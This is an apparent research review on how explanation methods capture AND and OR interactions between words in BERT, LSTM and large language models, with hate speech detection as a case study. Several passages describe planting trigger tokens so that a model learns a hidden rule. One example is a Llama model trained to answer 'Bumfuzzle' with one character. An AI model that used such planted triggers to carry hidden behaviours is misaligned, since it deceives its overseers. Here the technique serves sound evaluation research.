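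The paper suggests that the unshared terms behave like noise because they mostly cancel. That is possible, but cancelling terms can also be necessary for an exact description. Even the shortest description of ("not" and "good") or "terrible" contains a term of −1, and writing an OR of five words using only AND terms takes 31 terms, which add up to 1. Some of the unshared terms may also differ only because of the fit, since two fits of the same BERT model had little in common. Fitting each language model twice would show how many terms this affects.

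### Changing the format of a question

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AND and OR terms in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* to study why small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as whether the prompt said "Answers:" or "ANSWERS:". They masked words in the question and its options, but not in the format, and explained the log-odds of the correct answer. They replaced each masked word with the model's unknown-word token or, if there was none, usually its padding token.

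One question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. Its nine words and four one-word options give 8,192 masked versions. In the examples Qin and colleagues plotted, the largest 3% to 5% of the terms reproduced the model's outputs with little error.

When changing the format changed the answer, about half of the noticeable terms changed sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 3% to 7% stayed roughly the same. Even when the answer stayed the same, most terms were unstable.

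These figures may overstate how often an effect truly reverses. In the question about eggs, the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. This counts as a change of sign, but the effect almost disappeared rather than reversed. The researchers include a term if it is noticeable in either format, so such cases could be common. Some changes may also come from fitting each format separately.

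Qin and colleagues combined the changes into a score for each model, from 0 if every term stays the same to 2 if every term changes sign. The scores ranged from 1.27 for the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were generally more stable, and giving a model one solved example also increased its stability. In each case, the improvement came mostly from terms with few words. Models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers, which suggests that the score measures a real property of the models, even if individual terms are uncertain.

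### What changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Researchers disagree about how much it helps large language models. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the terms of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models while fine-tuning them on data sets of emotions, legal questions and general instructions. They varied a sample of the words in each prompt by masking them with a fixed embedding. They then explained the model's log-odds for the whole target answer, summed over its tokens.

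Zhang and colleagues sorted the terms by whether they disappeared, survived or first appeared during fine-tuning. Many disappeared within about the first 1,000 training steps. These tended to involve many words, cancel one another and be absent from other models. The surviving terms were mostly simple and raised the score of the target answer. With further training, new terms appeared that resembled the lost ones, and the gap between the model's errors on training data and on test data widened. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, that it does so quickly, and that the terms could help to decide when to stop training.

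The widening gap between training and test errors is independent evidence of overfitting, so the conclusion about later training doesn't depend only on the terms. The claim that the early losses were noise is less certain. Terms with many words are the most sensitive to small errors in the output, which could make them appear or disappear even if the model's use of those words had barely changed.

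### Does the mask create the terms?

Every term depends on what replaces the masked words. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that each option has weaknesses. They defend using a special token as the standard choice for text, and argue that it removes the word's meaning without creating unfamiliar inputs. The claim about unfamiliar inputs is doubtful, because Crothers and colleagues found that masking even two words makes a short review unfamiliar to a classifier.

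The choice of mask also complicates comparisons between models. The token that Qin and colleagues used as a mask for many of the Qwen models also marks the end of a text. One of these models might treat a masked word as a break between two documents, while another model treats it as an unknown word. Part of the difference in their scores could then come from the mask.

Unfamiliar inputs should distort short AND terms more than short OR terms. If we apply the formulas to the whole output, an AND term for two words uses texts with all the other selected words masked, while an OR term for two words uses texts with at most two words masked. The sparse fit makes this difference less clear because it adjusts both parts of the output together.

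### Words outside the selection

Varying only ten words can hide an interaction or change its apparent size. Suppose a review contains "boring", "disappointing" and "dull", and any one of them is enough for a negative label. If "dull" is not among the ten words, it stays visible in every masked version, so the label never changes and every term except the constant is 0.

Leaving one word of an AND out of the analysis makes the interaction look smaller than it is. Chen and colleagues skipped pronouns and other words with little meaning of their own when they analysed film reviews. In "take it easy", this would leave "it" always visible, and the fit would produce an AND of two words instead of three.

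Chen and colleagues reply that the terms are meant to explain only how the selected words interact while the rest of the text stays the same. They also analysed some film-review sentences in full. Each had 15 tokens and therefore 32,768 masked versions, and the largest terms again reproduced the outputs closely. This answers the objection for short sentences, but the approach still cannot analyse a review of several hundred words in full.

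For longer texts, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* points to methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX, which find the largest interactions without trying every mask. It also suggests treating whole phrases or sentences as single units. Qin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they merge related words this way. Merging is reasonable for studying how parts of a text interact, but it hides any AND or OR inside a phrase. If "not good" is one unit, the terms can't show that the classifier needs both words.

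### Is a term part of the network?

The terms describe how a network's output depends on the words, but not how the network produces that output. Two networks that give the same outputs on all the masked texts will get the same terms from the same fit, even if one computes the answer and the other looks it up in a table. Qin and colleagues treat the terms as the patterns that make up a model's internal logic, partly because the terms always reproduce its output, but any function has terms that do this.

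Zhang, Ren and Lou are more cautious, accepting that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent what a network has learned. They also accept that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the network's true function, and describe it as a projection of the network's patterns onto a simpler form that people can read. They argue that the terms may still be more fundamental than individual neurons, because the same terms recur across inputs and models. For a network that recognizes glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 terms covered 83% of the noticeable terms in a typical image.

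Terms that recur across inputs are less likely to be accidents of a single one. But recurrence doesn't show that the network has corresponding components, since two models that respond similarly to the same words will have similar terms even if they work differently inside. To find out whether a network has a component that acts as an OR, researchers have to change its internal values, as in activation patching.

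## Classifiers trained on a known rule

With a hand-written rule, such as the one that looks for "nice" and "good", we know what an explanation should contain, but the rule is not a neural network. To test explanations on a neural network with a known rule, researchers can insert artificial words into its training texts and let those words determine the label. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT and an LSTM. They call such a rule a shortcut because a model can use it to get the right label without understanding the text.

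Real classifiers learn shortcuts too. Bastings and colleagues point to BERT models that largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". This is an AND, since "3" alone is no evidence of a negative review. A list of word scores can easily obscure the fact that the words must occur together. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) includes a negative review that ends with "Rating: 4/10". One attribution method gave its top score, 0.869, to "10", which is informative only together with the "4".

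### Planting a rule in real texts

The protocol has four main steps:

1. Copy some texts from a data set with two labels, insert artificial tokens at random positions, and set each copy's label by the rule. The copies make the data set 20% larger.
2. Train one model on the enlarged data and another of the same type on the original data.
3. Check that the first model uses the rule.
4. Score the words of new texts that contain the tokens, and see whether the tokens come out on top.

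Bastings and colleagues planted three rules:

- **Single token:** "#0" gives a text label 0, and "#1" gives it label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third token, the context token, is also present. This is an AND.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" followed by "#1" gives label 0, and the reverse order gives label 1. Neither token determines the label alone.

For the two-token rules, just one of the tokens was also inserted into some original texts without changing their labels, so the training data included examples in which one token was not enough to change the label.

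Each rule was planted in short SST film reviews, IMDB film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. A review's label depends on its dominant sentiment, but a single toxic phrase is enough to make a comment toxic, so the toxicity labels already follow an OR rule before any tokens are planted.

On new texts with planted tokens, every model trained on the enlarged data was at least 99.7% accurate. The models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, which is chance, so the rest of the text did not help predict the label. On unaltered texts, the planted rules lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

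Such checks are necessary because a model may not use every pattern in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns associated with a label in a data set of sentence pairs, and could confirm that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six.

### From one token to two

The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks first (for the single-token rule) or in the top two (for the others). Random rankings scored 0.10 or less.

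Two of the methods use the gradient with respect to a word's embedding. This gradient is a vector with one component for each number in the embedding. The gradient norm is the vector's length, so it is never negative. Gradient times input multiplies each component by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds the products, so its score can be positive or negative. The table also includes LIME, run with 3,000 masked copies of each text.

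| Method and model | SST, single token | SST, AND | IMDB, single token | IMDB, AND | Toxicity, single token | Toxicity, AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient norm, LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
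| LIME, BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| LIME, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

A method that works for a single token can fail when the rule needs two. Gradient times input is perfect on the LSTM with the single-token rule, but its precision on IMDB drops to 0.35 with the AND rule. LIME's precision on BERT drops from 1.00 to 0.59 on the toxicity data. The gradient norm's precision on BERT stays between 0.87 and 1.00 for all three rules. On the LSTM, its precision is only about 0.50 for the AND rule, as it would be if the method always found one token and missed the other.

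The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because gradient times input still has a precision of 0.81 with the ordered pair for the LSTM on IMDB. Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking one has to go to find both tokens, which was 24 places on average for the ordered pair but 212 for the AND rule, compared with 161 for a random order. The method must therefore often have put one of the AND rule's two tokens near the bottom. This may have been the context token, which is the same for both labels and so doesn't favour either by itself.

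LIME's poor performance is more surprising, because in theory it gives both words of an AND a high score, about 0.63 each with the default weights. Sampling error explains little of it, since using 3,000 masked copies instead of 100 raised the precision on the toxicity data only from 0.54 to 0.59. BERT may have learned a rule that works in complete texts but fails when about half the words are missing, as in LIME's copies.

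Small choices within a method also affect the results. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking the norm lowers precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel. The performance of integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the choice of blank input. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple combinations of tokens in BERT, but they trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

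### What a planted AND leaves open

None of the three rules is an OR. A method that finds both tokens of an AND may miss both tokens of an OR, as the leave-one-out test does.

The gradient norm could have the same weakness. Bastings and colleagues found that it made no difference whether they used the gradient of the probability p or of the logit. This is because the gradient of p equals the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), which is the same for every word, so saturation in the final probability doesn't change the ranking. Saturation inside the network is still a problem. If the network computes an OR as x_A + x_B − x_A x_B, the slope is zero for both words when both are present. The good results for BERT come from rules in which both tokens matter, and may not carry over to an OR.

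Even a perfect ranking, with a precision of 1.00, would not identify the rule, because the two planted tokens should be at the top whether the model needs both or only one of them. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores do not reveal a model's logic or the interactions between words.

For the AND rule, the accuracy check also doesn't show that the model uses both tokens. All the test texts with a planted rule contain both, so a model that used only "#0" or "#1" and ignored the context token would also be 100% accurate on them. The training texts with just one token discourage this, but the reported accuracies don't cover such texts. If the model ignored the context token, a method would be right to rank that token low. The gradient norm ranked both tokens at the top for BERT, which suggests that BERT was at least sensitive to both.

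Testing each text with neither token, with each one alone and with both would show whether a classifier had learned the planted rule, including when that rule is an OR. The toxicity data can't replace this test, because nobody checked whether the models treat either of two toxic phrases in a comment as sufficient on its own.

### Two patches that each suffice

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) designed inputs for which an already trained image classifier behaved like an OR, rather than training the rule into a network. They placed two patches on a background of random noise and adjusted the pixels until either patch alone produced the same output as both together.

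They expected a good explanation to give both patches equal credit. To measure this, they calculated the correlation between the two patches' scores across images. A method that usually credits only one patch gets a negative correlation.

Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the output, had the lowest value, −0.68. It tended to select only one of the two patches, because adding the other would enlarge the region without changing the output. Text methods that return a single minimal sufficient subset have the same limitation.

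Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, had the highest correlation (0.70), but it also gave a lot of credit to a patch that Khakzar and colleagues had designed to have no effect on the output. They warn that some methods may highlight both sufficient patches only because they highlight everything, so a high correlation isn't necessarily a good sign. Of the nine methods, only Grad-CAM, which uses the activity of a deep layer, combined a positive correlation (0.24) with little credit for the irrelevant patch.

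Correlation is also an imperfect measure of equal credit, because a method that always gave the second patch a tenth of the first one's score would have a correlation of 1.

An OR built into a network produces a similar result. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues built a small transformer in which two attention heads, parts that pass information between words, form an AND, an OR or a sum. All three of the search methods they tried, which work by breaking parts of the network, found both heads of the AND and of the sum. For the OR, two methods found one head and the third found neither. One of the two that found a head was a greedy search, which removes parts one at a time. Once it has removed the first head, the second becomes necessary, so the search keeps it.

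### Either "a" before the "b"

Rules that combine AND and OR are a harder test. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several LSTMs by hand so that their behaviour was known exactly. One task was to accept a string of letters if it contained "a" before "b", "b" before "c", "c" before "d" or "d" before "c", with any letters in between. This rule is an OR of four ANDs in which the order matters.

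The string "aacb" qualifies because it has an "a" before the "b". It needs the "b" but only one of the two "a"s, just as "Tastes" in the beer review needs either "good" or "refreshing". Hao expected an explanation to highlight both "a"s and the "b", but not the "c". Two networks solved this task, one by counting letters and the other by moving between a fixed set of states. For at least one of them, the explanation methods tended to highlight the "c" or miss at least one "a".

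Across all his tasks, Hao concludes that each of the five methods he tried fails to produce the expected explanations. The leave-one-out test, though, predictably misses the "a"s, because the counting network tracks the number of "b"s that have an "a" before them, and that number stays at one if either "a" is masked. The result correctly shows that neither "a" is necessary, but Hao's standard does not measure necessity.

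The gradient methods should in theory give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, but their scores could differ noticeably between nearly identical networks.

### Which symbols belong together

Scores for pairs of words should do better, since they measure interactions directly. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested several such scores on small LSTMs trained to distinguish valid strings from slightly corrupted ones. They used only models with 100% accuracy on both training and test strings, arguing that a model can't be perfect without learning the rule.

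In one of Jumelet and Zuidema's artificial languages, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same. In another, Dyck-2, a string is valid if its round and square brackets are matched and correctly nested. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the others and noted where its true partner ranked. A score of 1 means the partner always ranked first, and random rankings score about 0.5.

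The results depended heavily on what replaced the masked symbols. These are the scores for the brackets:

| Method | Zeros | The other type of bracket | Brackets sampled to fit the visible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols together | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | not tested |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | not tested |

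Swapping round and square brackets works well because changing one bracket of a pair makes the string invalid, while changing both leaves it valid. The classifier's outputs therefore show which brackets belong together. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that it is unclear what the equivalent swap would be for ordinary words.

They conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail to find the right interactions. That is fair for the brackets but too strong for the simpler language, where each method got a perfect score with a suitable replacement. Archipelago scored 1.00 with replacements from invalid strings and 0.24 with replacements from valid ones, while Integrated Hessians scored 0.31 and 1.00 respectively.

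These languages don't contain an OR either. Two matching symbols resemble an AND because changing either one makes the string invalid, but they aren't a pure AND because changing both to another matching pair keeps it valid. The measure also records only which symbols interact most strongly, so it doesn't test whether a method can distinguish words that each suffice from words that must occur together.

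Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They treated each word's partner as the word it depends on grammatically, according to a parser. The best score, 0.76, came from replacing both words at once with the padding token. Replacing words with zeros, which had worked poorly for the brackets, gave some of the best results here. But it isn't known whether RoBERTa relies on these grammatical links, so a low score could mean that the method missed them or that RoBERTa doesn't use them. Jumelet and Zuidema regard the step from small, controlled tests to large language models as a key open problem.

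### What counts as the right answer for an OR

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes both AND and OR, but only for tables of true-or-false inputs, with ten inputs in the experiments. Its answer key divides the credit equally among the inputs that would all have to change to reverse the output. When all ten inputs are true, each gets the same share under AND as under OR, so a method can get full marks without distinguishing the two rules.

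On networks with hand-set weights, the average squared error was the same for the AND and OR rules: 0.064 for LIME and 0.010 for a sampling method for Shapley values. The two tests are nearly symmetric, because any one false input makes an AND false, just as any one true input makes an OR true. If all combinations of ten inputs are equally common, only one in 1,024 makes the AND true. In almost all the others, several inputs are false and any one of them is enough to make the output false, so most of the examples meant to test AND have the same redundancy as an OR.

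*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) and *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) specify the expected explanation separately for each output. All the inputs are important when an AND is true or an OR is false. When an AND is false, one false input is enough to explain the output.

The only text test in *XAI-Units* uses a single trigger word. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to respond to any prompt containing "Bumfuzzle" with one particular Chinese character. On the most strongly trained version, the leave-one-out test got a perfect score of 1.00, compared with 0.67 for sampled Shapley values and 0.37 for LIME. A single trigger is the ideal case for the leave-one-out test because the word is necessary and sufficient for the response.

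Researchers also disagree about how to divide credit in an OR. Khakzar and colleagues want both sufficient patches to get equal credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which tests prompts with duplicated or overlapping text, treats giving credit to the duplicates as a fault. Its proposed method, RISE, is designed to move credit from redundant copies to parts of the prompt with unique information. A method that passes one of these tests could therefore fail the other.

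## Necessary and sufficient words in hate speech detection

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members because they belong to it. Under this definition, the correct rule is an AND, because a text needs both abuse and a protected target. "I really can't stand cauliflower" has no protected target, and "I love immigrants" has no abuse.

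HateCheck is a collection of 3,728 short English sentences for testing hate speech detectors. Most come from filling templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]" with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants.

Classifiers often learn a different rule. One BERT model in the original tests wrongly flagged 79% of the neutral sentences that mention a protected group, such as "I live with two Muslims". It also flagged 72% of insults to individuals that had nothing to do with a group, such as "You make me sick". Either part was usually enough for this model, so it behaved more like an OR than an AND. (It flagged only 12% of insults to objects, so the abuse usually had to concern people.)

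A Shapley value can't reveal this mistake because it is the same under OR and AND. Balkır and colleagues instead give each word separate scores for necessity and sufficiency.

### Two scores for each word

Their definitions come from *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021), which applies them to tables of data. Suppose a classifier f gives a text the label y, and the text contains the word a. If c is a variant of the text, a′ a different word in the same place and y′ the other label, then

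necessity = P( f(c with a′ instead of a) = y′, given that c contains a and f(c) = y )

sufficiency = P( f(c with a instead of a′) = y, given that c contains a′ and f(c) = y′ )

We measure a word's necessity by replacing it in variants that have both the word and the label, and counting how often the label changes. We measure its sufficiency by inserting it into variants that have neither, and counting how often the label appears.

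Doing this separately for every word would take too many calls to the model, so Balkır and colleagues use each altered copy to score several words at once:

1. Mask a random set of words in the text.
2. Fill the gaps with new words from a language model, and run the classifier.
3. For the necessity of a word, take the copies that lost it and calculate how often the label changed. A copy with k masked words has a weight of 1/k.
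4. For the sufficiency of a word, take the copies that kept it and calculate how often the label stayed the same. If the text has n words, a copy with k masked words has a weight of 1/(n − k).

The weights divide credit for each result among the words tested. If masking three words removes the label, each gets a third of the credit. If the classifier still assigns the label when only one original word is left, that word gets all the credit. The copies of the text with the highest weights are those that mask a single word (leave-one-out) or keep a single word (keep-only).

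### "I hate women", mask by mask

Suppose an ideal classifier is given "I hate women", each possible mask occurs once, and the replacements are always harmless. Four masks include "women": "women" alone (weight 1), "women" with "I" (½), "women" with "hate" (½), and all three words (⅓). The hateful label disappears in all four cases, so the necessity of "women" is 1.

Three masks leave "women" in place: "I" (weight ½), "hate" (½), and both (1). The label stays the same only when just "I" is masked, so the sufficiency of "women" is ½ divided by the total weight of 2, or 0.25. It isn't 0 because that copy still contains "hate".

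The same calculation for three faulty classifiers gives different pairs of scores:

| What the classifier requires | Necessity of "women" | Sufficiency of "women" | Shapley value | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse and a target | 1 | 0.25 | ½ | none |
| Only a target | 1 | 1 | 1 | flags "I love women" |
| Only abuse | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0 | flags "I hate oranges" |
| Either one | 0.36 | 1 | ½ | flags both |

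Necessity differs between the first two rules and the last two, and sufficiency shows whether the group's name alone is enough for a classifier to predict hate speech. The Shapley value is the same for the ideal classifier and the one that makes both mistakes.

### Why the replacements come from harmless texts

To get fluent copies, Balkır and colleagues first tried filling the gaps with BERT's predictions, but these were mostly the same few common words. They then used a version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, that fills each gap with one to seven tokens.

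The model that fills the gaps was trained on 130,430 posts and comments from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites, all labelled harmless by people. If the training data had included hateful texts, the model might often have filled the gap in "___ women" with something hateful. An ideal classifier would then correctly flag the new text, and "women" would look sufficient even though the new words were responsible. Harmless replacements also keep the necessity score from being too low. If the model replaced "women" in "I hate women" with the name of another protected group, the text would still be hateful, and "women" would look unnecessary.

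The method's disadvantages are that it needs labelled harmless texts and explains only the hateful label. Balkır and colleagues consider the second limitation reasonable, since it is hard to say why an ordinary remark about wanting coffee is not hate speech.

### Six classifiers and two groups

The researchers trained six BERT classifiers, two on each of three data sets named after their first authors: Founta and Davidson (both from Twitter) and Vidgen (from Reddit). One classifier in each pair learned to detect hate speech and the other abuse in general, which doesn't have to target a protected group. The researchers then scored the words in 120 explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences about women or Muslims, using about 100 altered copies of the sentence to calculate each score for a word.

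They expected that a classifier with a high sufficiency score for a group's name would also flag harmless sentences about that group. The table compares the average sufficiency with the share of neutral or positive sentences that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences flagged, women | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences flagged, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
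| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

For the Founta hate classifier, "Muslims" was nearly enough by itself to produce a hate prediction, while "women" was not. As predicted, the classifier wrongly flagged text mentioning Muslims more often than text mentioning women.

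SHAP missed some of these differences. It gave "Muslims" an average score of 0.39 for the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 for the Davidson abuse classifier, although the first flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the second only 22%. The word's sufficiency scores for the two classifiers, 0.82 and 0.41, reflect this difference. "Women" had a similar SHAP score of 0.36 for the Founta hate classifier, which flagged only 2% of the harmless sentences about women. Based on the published averages for all 12 combinations of classifier and group, sufficiency has a correlation of 0.95 with the false positive rate, and SHAP has a correlation of 0.76. LIME did worse. Its average score for "Muslims" was slightly below zero for the Davidson hate classifier, which flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims.

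The predictions about necessity had more exceptions. Balkır and colleagues expected the group's name to be less necessary for abuse classifiers than for hate classifiers. They also expected classifiers with low necessity scores to flag more abuse that doesn't target a protected group.

| Classifier | Necessity of "women" | Necessity of "Muslims" | Flagged: abuse of other groups | Flagged: abuse of individuals | Flagged: abuse of objects |
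|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.89 | 19% | 15% | 5% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.65 | 45% | 72% | 37% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.91 | 37% | 18% | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.83 | 26% | 28% | 14% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.97 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.82 | 40% | 61% | 0% |

The first prediction was right in five of six comparisons. The exception was "women" in the Davidson data, which was more necessary for abuse (0.82) than for hate (0.58).

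The second prediction fits the Founta abuse and Vidgen hate classifiers, which are at opposite extremes on both measures. But the two abuse classifiers trained on Davidson and Vidgen had almost the same necessity scores, and one flagged 28% of the insults to individuals while the other flagged 61%. (This is a mistake only by HateCheck's standard, since an abuse classifier is supposed to flag insults to anyone.)

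GPT-2's replacements may explain the high necessity scores of the Vidgen abuse classifier. GPT-2 often replaced the group's name with an activity or event, as in "I hate surprises". The classifier never flagged abuse of objects, so it probably didn't flag these sentences, which made the group's name look necessary. If GPT-2 had used a person's name instead, the classifier might still have flagged the sentence, and the necessity score would have been lower.

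### How strong the evidence is

The link between sufficiency and false positives is close, but the evidence comes from six BERT classifiers, each trained once, and two groups. There were only 45 harmless sentences per group, so the 2% for women represents a single sentence. Balkır and colleagues also scored words only in hateful sentences that each classifier had flagged, so the averages for different classifiers may come from different sentences.

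The estimates are also simpler than the definitions. Sufficiency is defined by adding the word to a harmless text, but the estimate keeps the word in the original text and replaces others, so some of the remaining words may preserve the label. In "These Muslims disgust me so much", the Founta hate classifier's sufficiency scores for "me" and "much" were 0.29 and 0.37, presumably because "Muslims" remained in many of the copies. The average of 0.29 for "women" could therefore come from a classifier that never treats the word as enough on its own, like the ideal one in the worked example.

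The replacements were uneven in quality and tended to get worse as the number of gaps rose. This probably doesn't affect the main result, because using BERT's mask token instead changed the sufficiency scores by at most 0.01. The necessity scores fell by 0.03 to 0.35, though the overall pattern stayed the same. Necessity scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies fill the gaps in the same way.

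### Which other words does a necessary word need?

A word with high necessity and low sufficiency needs other words to produce the prediction, but the two scores don't identify those other words. In "These women disgust me so much", "women" had a necessity of 0.99 for the Founta hate classifier and "disgust" had 0.96, while both had low sufficiency. A reader would probably guess that these two words must occur together, but the scores don't show whether "These", with a necessity of 0.81, belongs to the same combination.

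Longer comments are harder to interpret. If a comment contains two hateful statements about different groups, neither group's name is necessary or sufficient. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and usually contain only one such statement, so the experiment hardly tests this case.

Scoring sets of words would help identify words that must occur together. Watson and colleagues search for the smallest sets of features whose probability of sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, then measure how much of the outcome those sets account for together. With an ideal classifier, such a search should return "hate" and "women" as one set for "I hate women". The altered copies that Balkır and colleagues produced could also provide estimates of pairwise interaction scores, since many lack several words at once.

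Any test of a combination also depends on the other words in the text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) studies features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as "not" in a sentence that contradicts another. Testing whether a model relies on such a feature alone requires keeping it and changing the rest of the text, which introduces new features. The paper illustrates the problem with pairs of sentences that share most of their words although the first doesn't imply the second. RoBERTa classified 94% of such pairs correctly when they came from its usual data set, but only 56% when they came from a set with less familiar grammar. The first result suggests that shared words are rarely sufficient for the model to predict an implication, while the second suggests that they often are.

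Even together, abuse and a protected target aren't always sufficient to make a sentence hate speech. "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" contains both but objects to the abuse. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues tested three RoBERTa classifiers on 140 sentences of this kind and 140 that really were hateful. They averaged each classifier's accuracy over all possible thresholds and subtracted the average from 1, so a classifier that can't distinguish the two kinds gets 0.5. The three classifiers got 0.5, 0.41 and 0.40, so all of them came close to treating the combination as sufficient. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that sentences opposing hate speech were also the hardest in HateCheck for the language models it tested.

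### Commercial filters and language models

The mistakes that Balkır and colleagues found also occur in commercial products. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of five moderation services. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. SHAP scores showed that group names such as "gay" and "jews" often contributed to false positives. The services also missed hateful texts that referred to a group indirectly. These errors suggest that the services sometimes treated a group's name as sufficient for flagging a text and sometimes as necessary, but SHAP scores can't distinguish the two.

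Hartmann and colleagues also replaced the names of minority groups with those of majority groups. The swaps changed scores less in hateful texts than in harmless ones, which the researchers attribute to saturation. An auditor who tested only hateful texts could therefore miss much of the bias. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that the problem persists. Google's Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones.

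Language models used as moderators make different mistakes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them on 421 HateCheck templates, with one version of each template for each of the seven protected groups. The target part of the rule is itself an OR, because any protected group is enough, so swapping one group for another should never change the label.

All four models were at least 95% accurate on HateCheck, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. The different labels show that the models didn't treat the groups as interchangeable, though Hy4's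 stated reasons may not have caused its decisions.

HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding the definition to the prompt reduced the gaps only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, compared with about three expected by chance. In 24 of these, they flagged abuse with no protected target, such as "You are human garbage", so abuse alone was sometimes enough for them to label a sentence as hate speech. Differences between groups in false positives mostly disappeared when the wording was the same.

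Researchers can also study a language model's rule by asking the model for its reasons. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* treats toxicity as an OR over harmful factors. One such factor is enough to make a text toxic, so each reason for calling a text harmless is necessary. In the experiments, three Llama models and a Ministral model explained their decisions on five data sets. They then judged whether a single reason was enough for "toxic", or whether anything was missing when one reason for "non-toxic" was left out. The models often failed to apply the OR logic to their own reasons.

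*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with models' behaviour. Eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5 and named the three most important risk factors. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to get around a model's safety rules or a request for illegal advice. The researchers measured a passage's necessity by removing it and its sufficiency by removing all the others.

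The order in which the models listed factors had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. In 26% of comparisons, a factor the model left out was more necessary than the least necessary one it listed, and the equivalent figure for sufficiency was 9%. The models listed attempts to get around safety rules most often, although harmful requests had the highest average scores on both measures.

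However, a passage with a low necessity score can still be harmful. If two passages would each justify a rating of 5, both get a necessity of 0.

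## A fact stated twice in a document given to a language model

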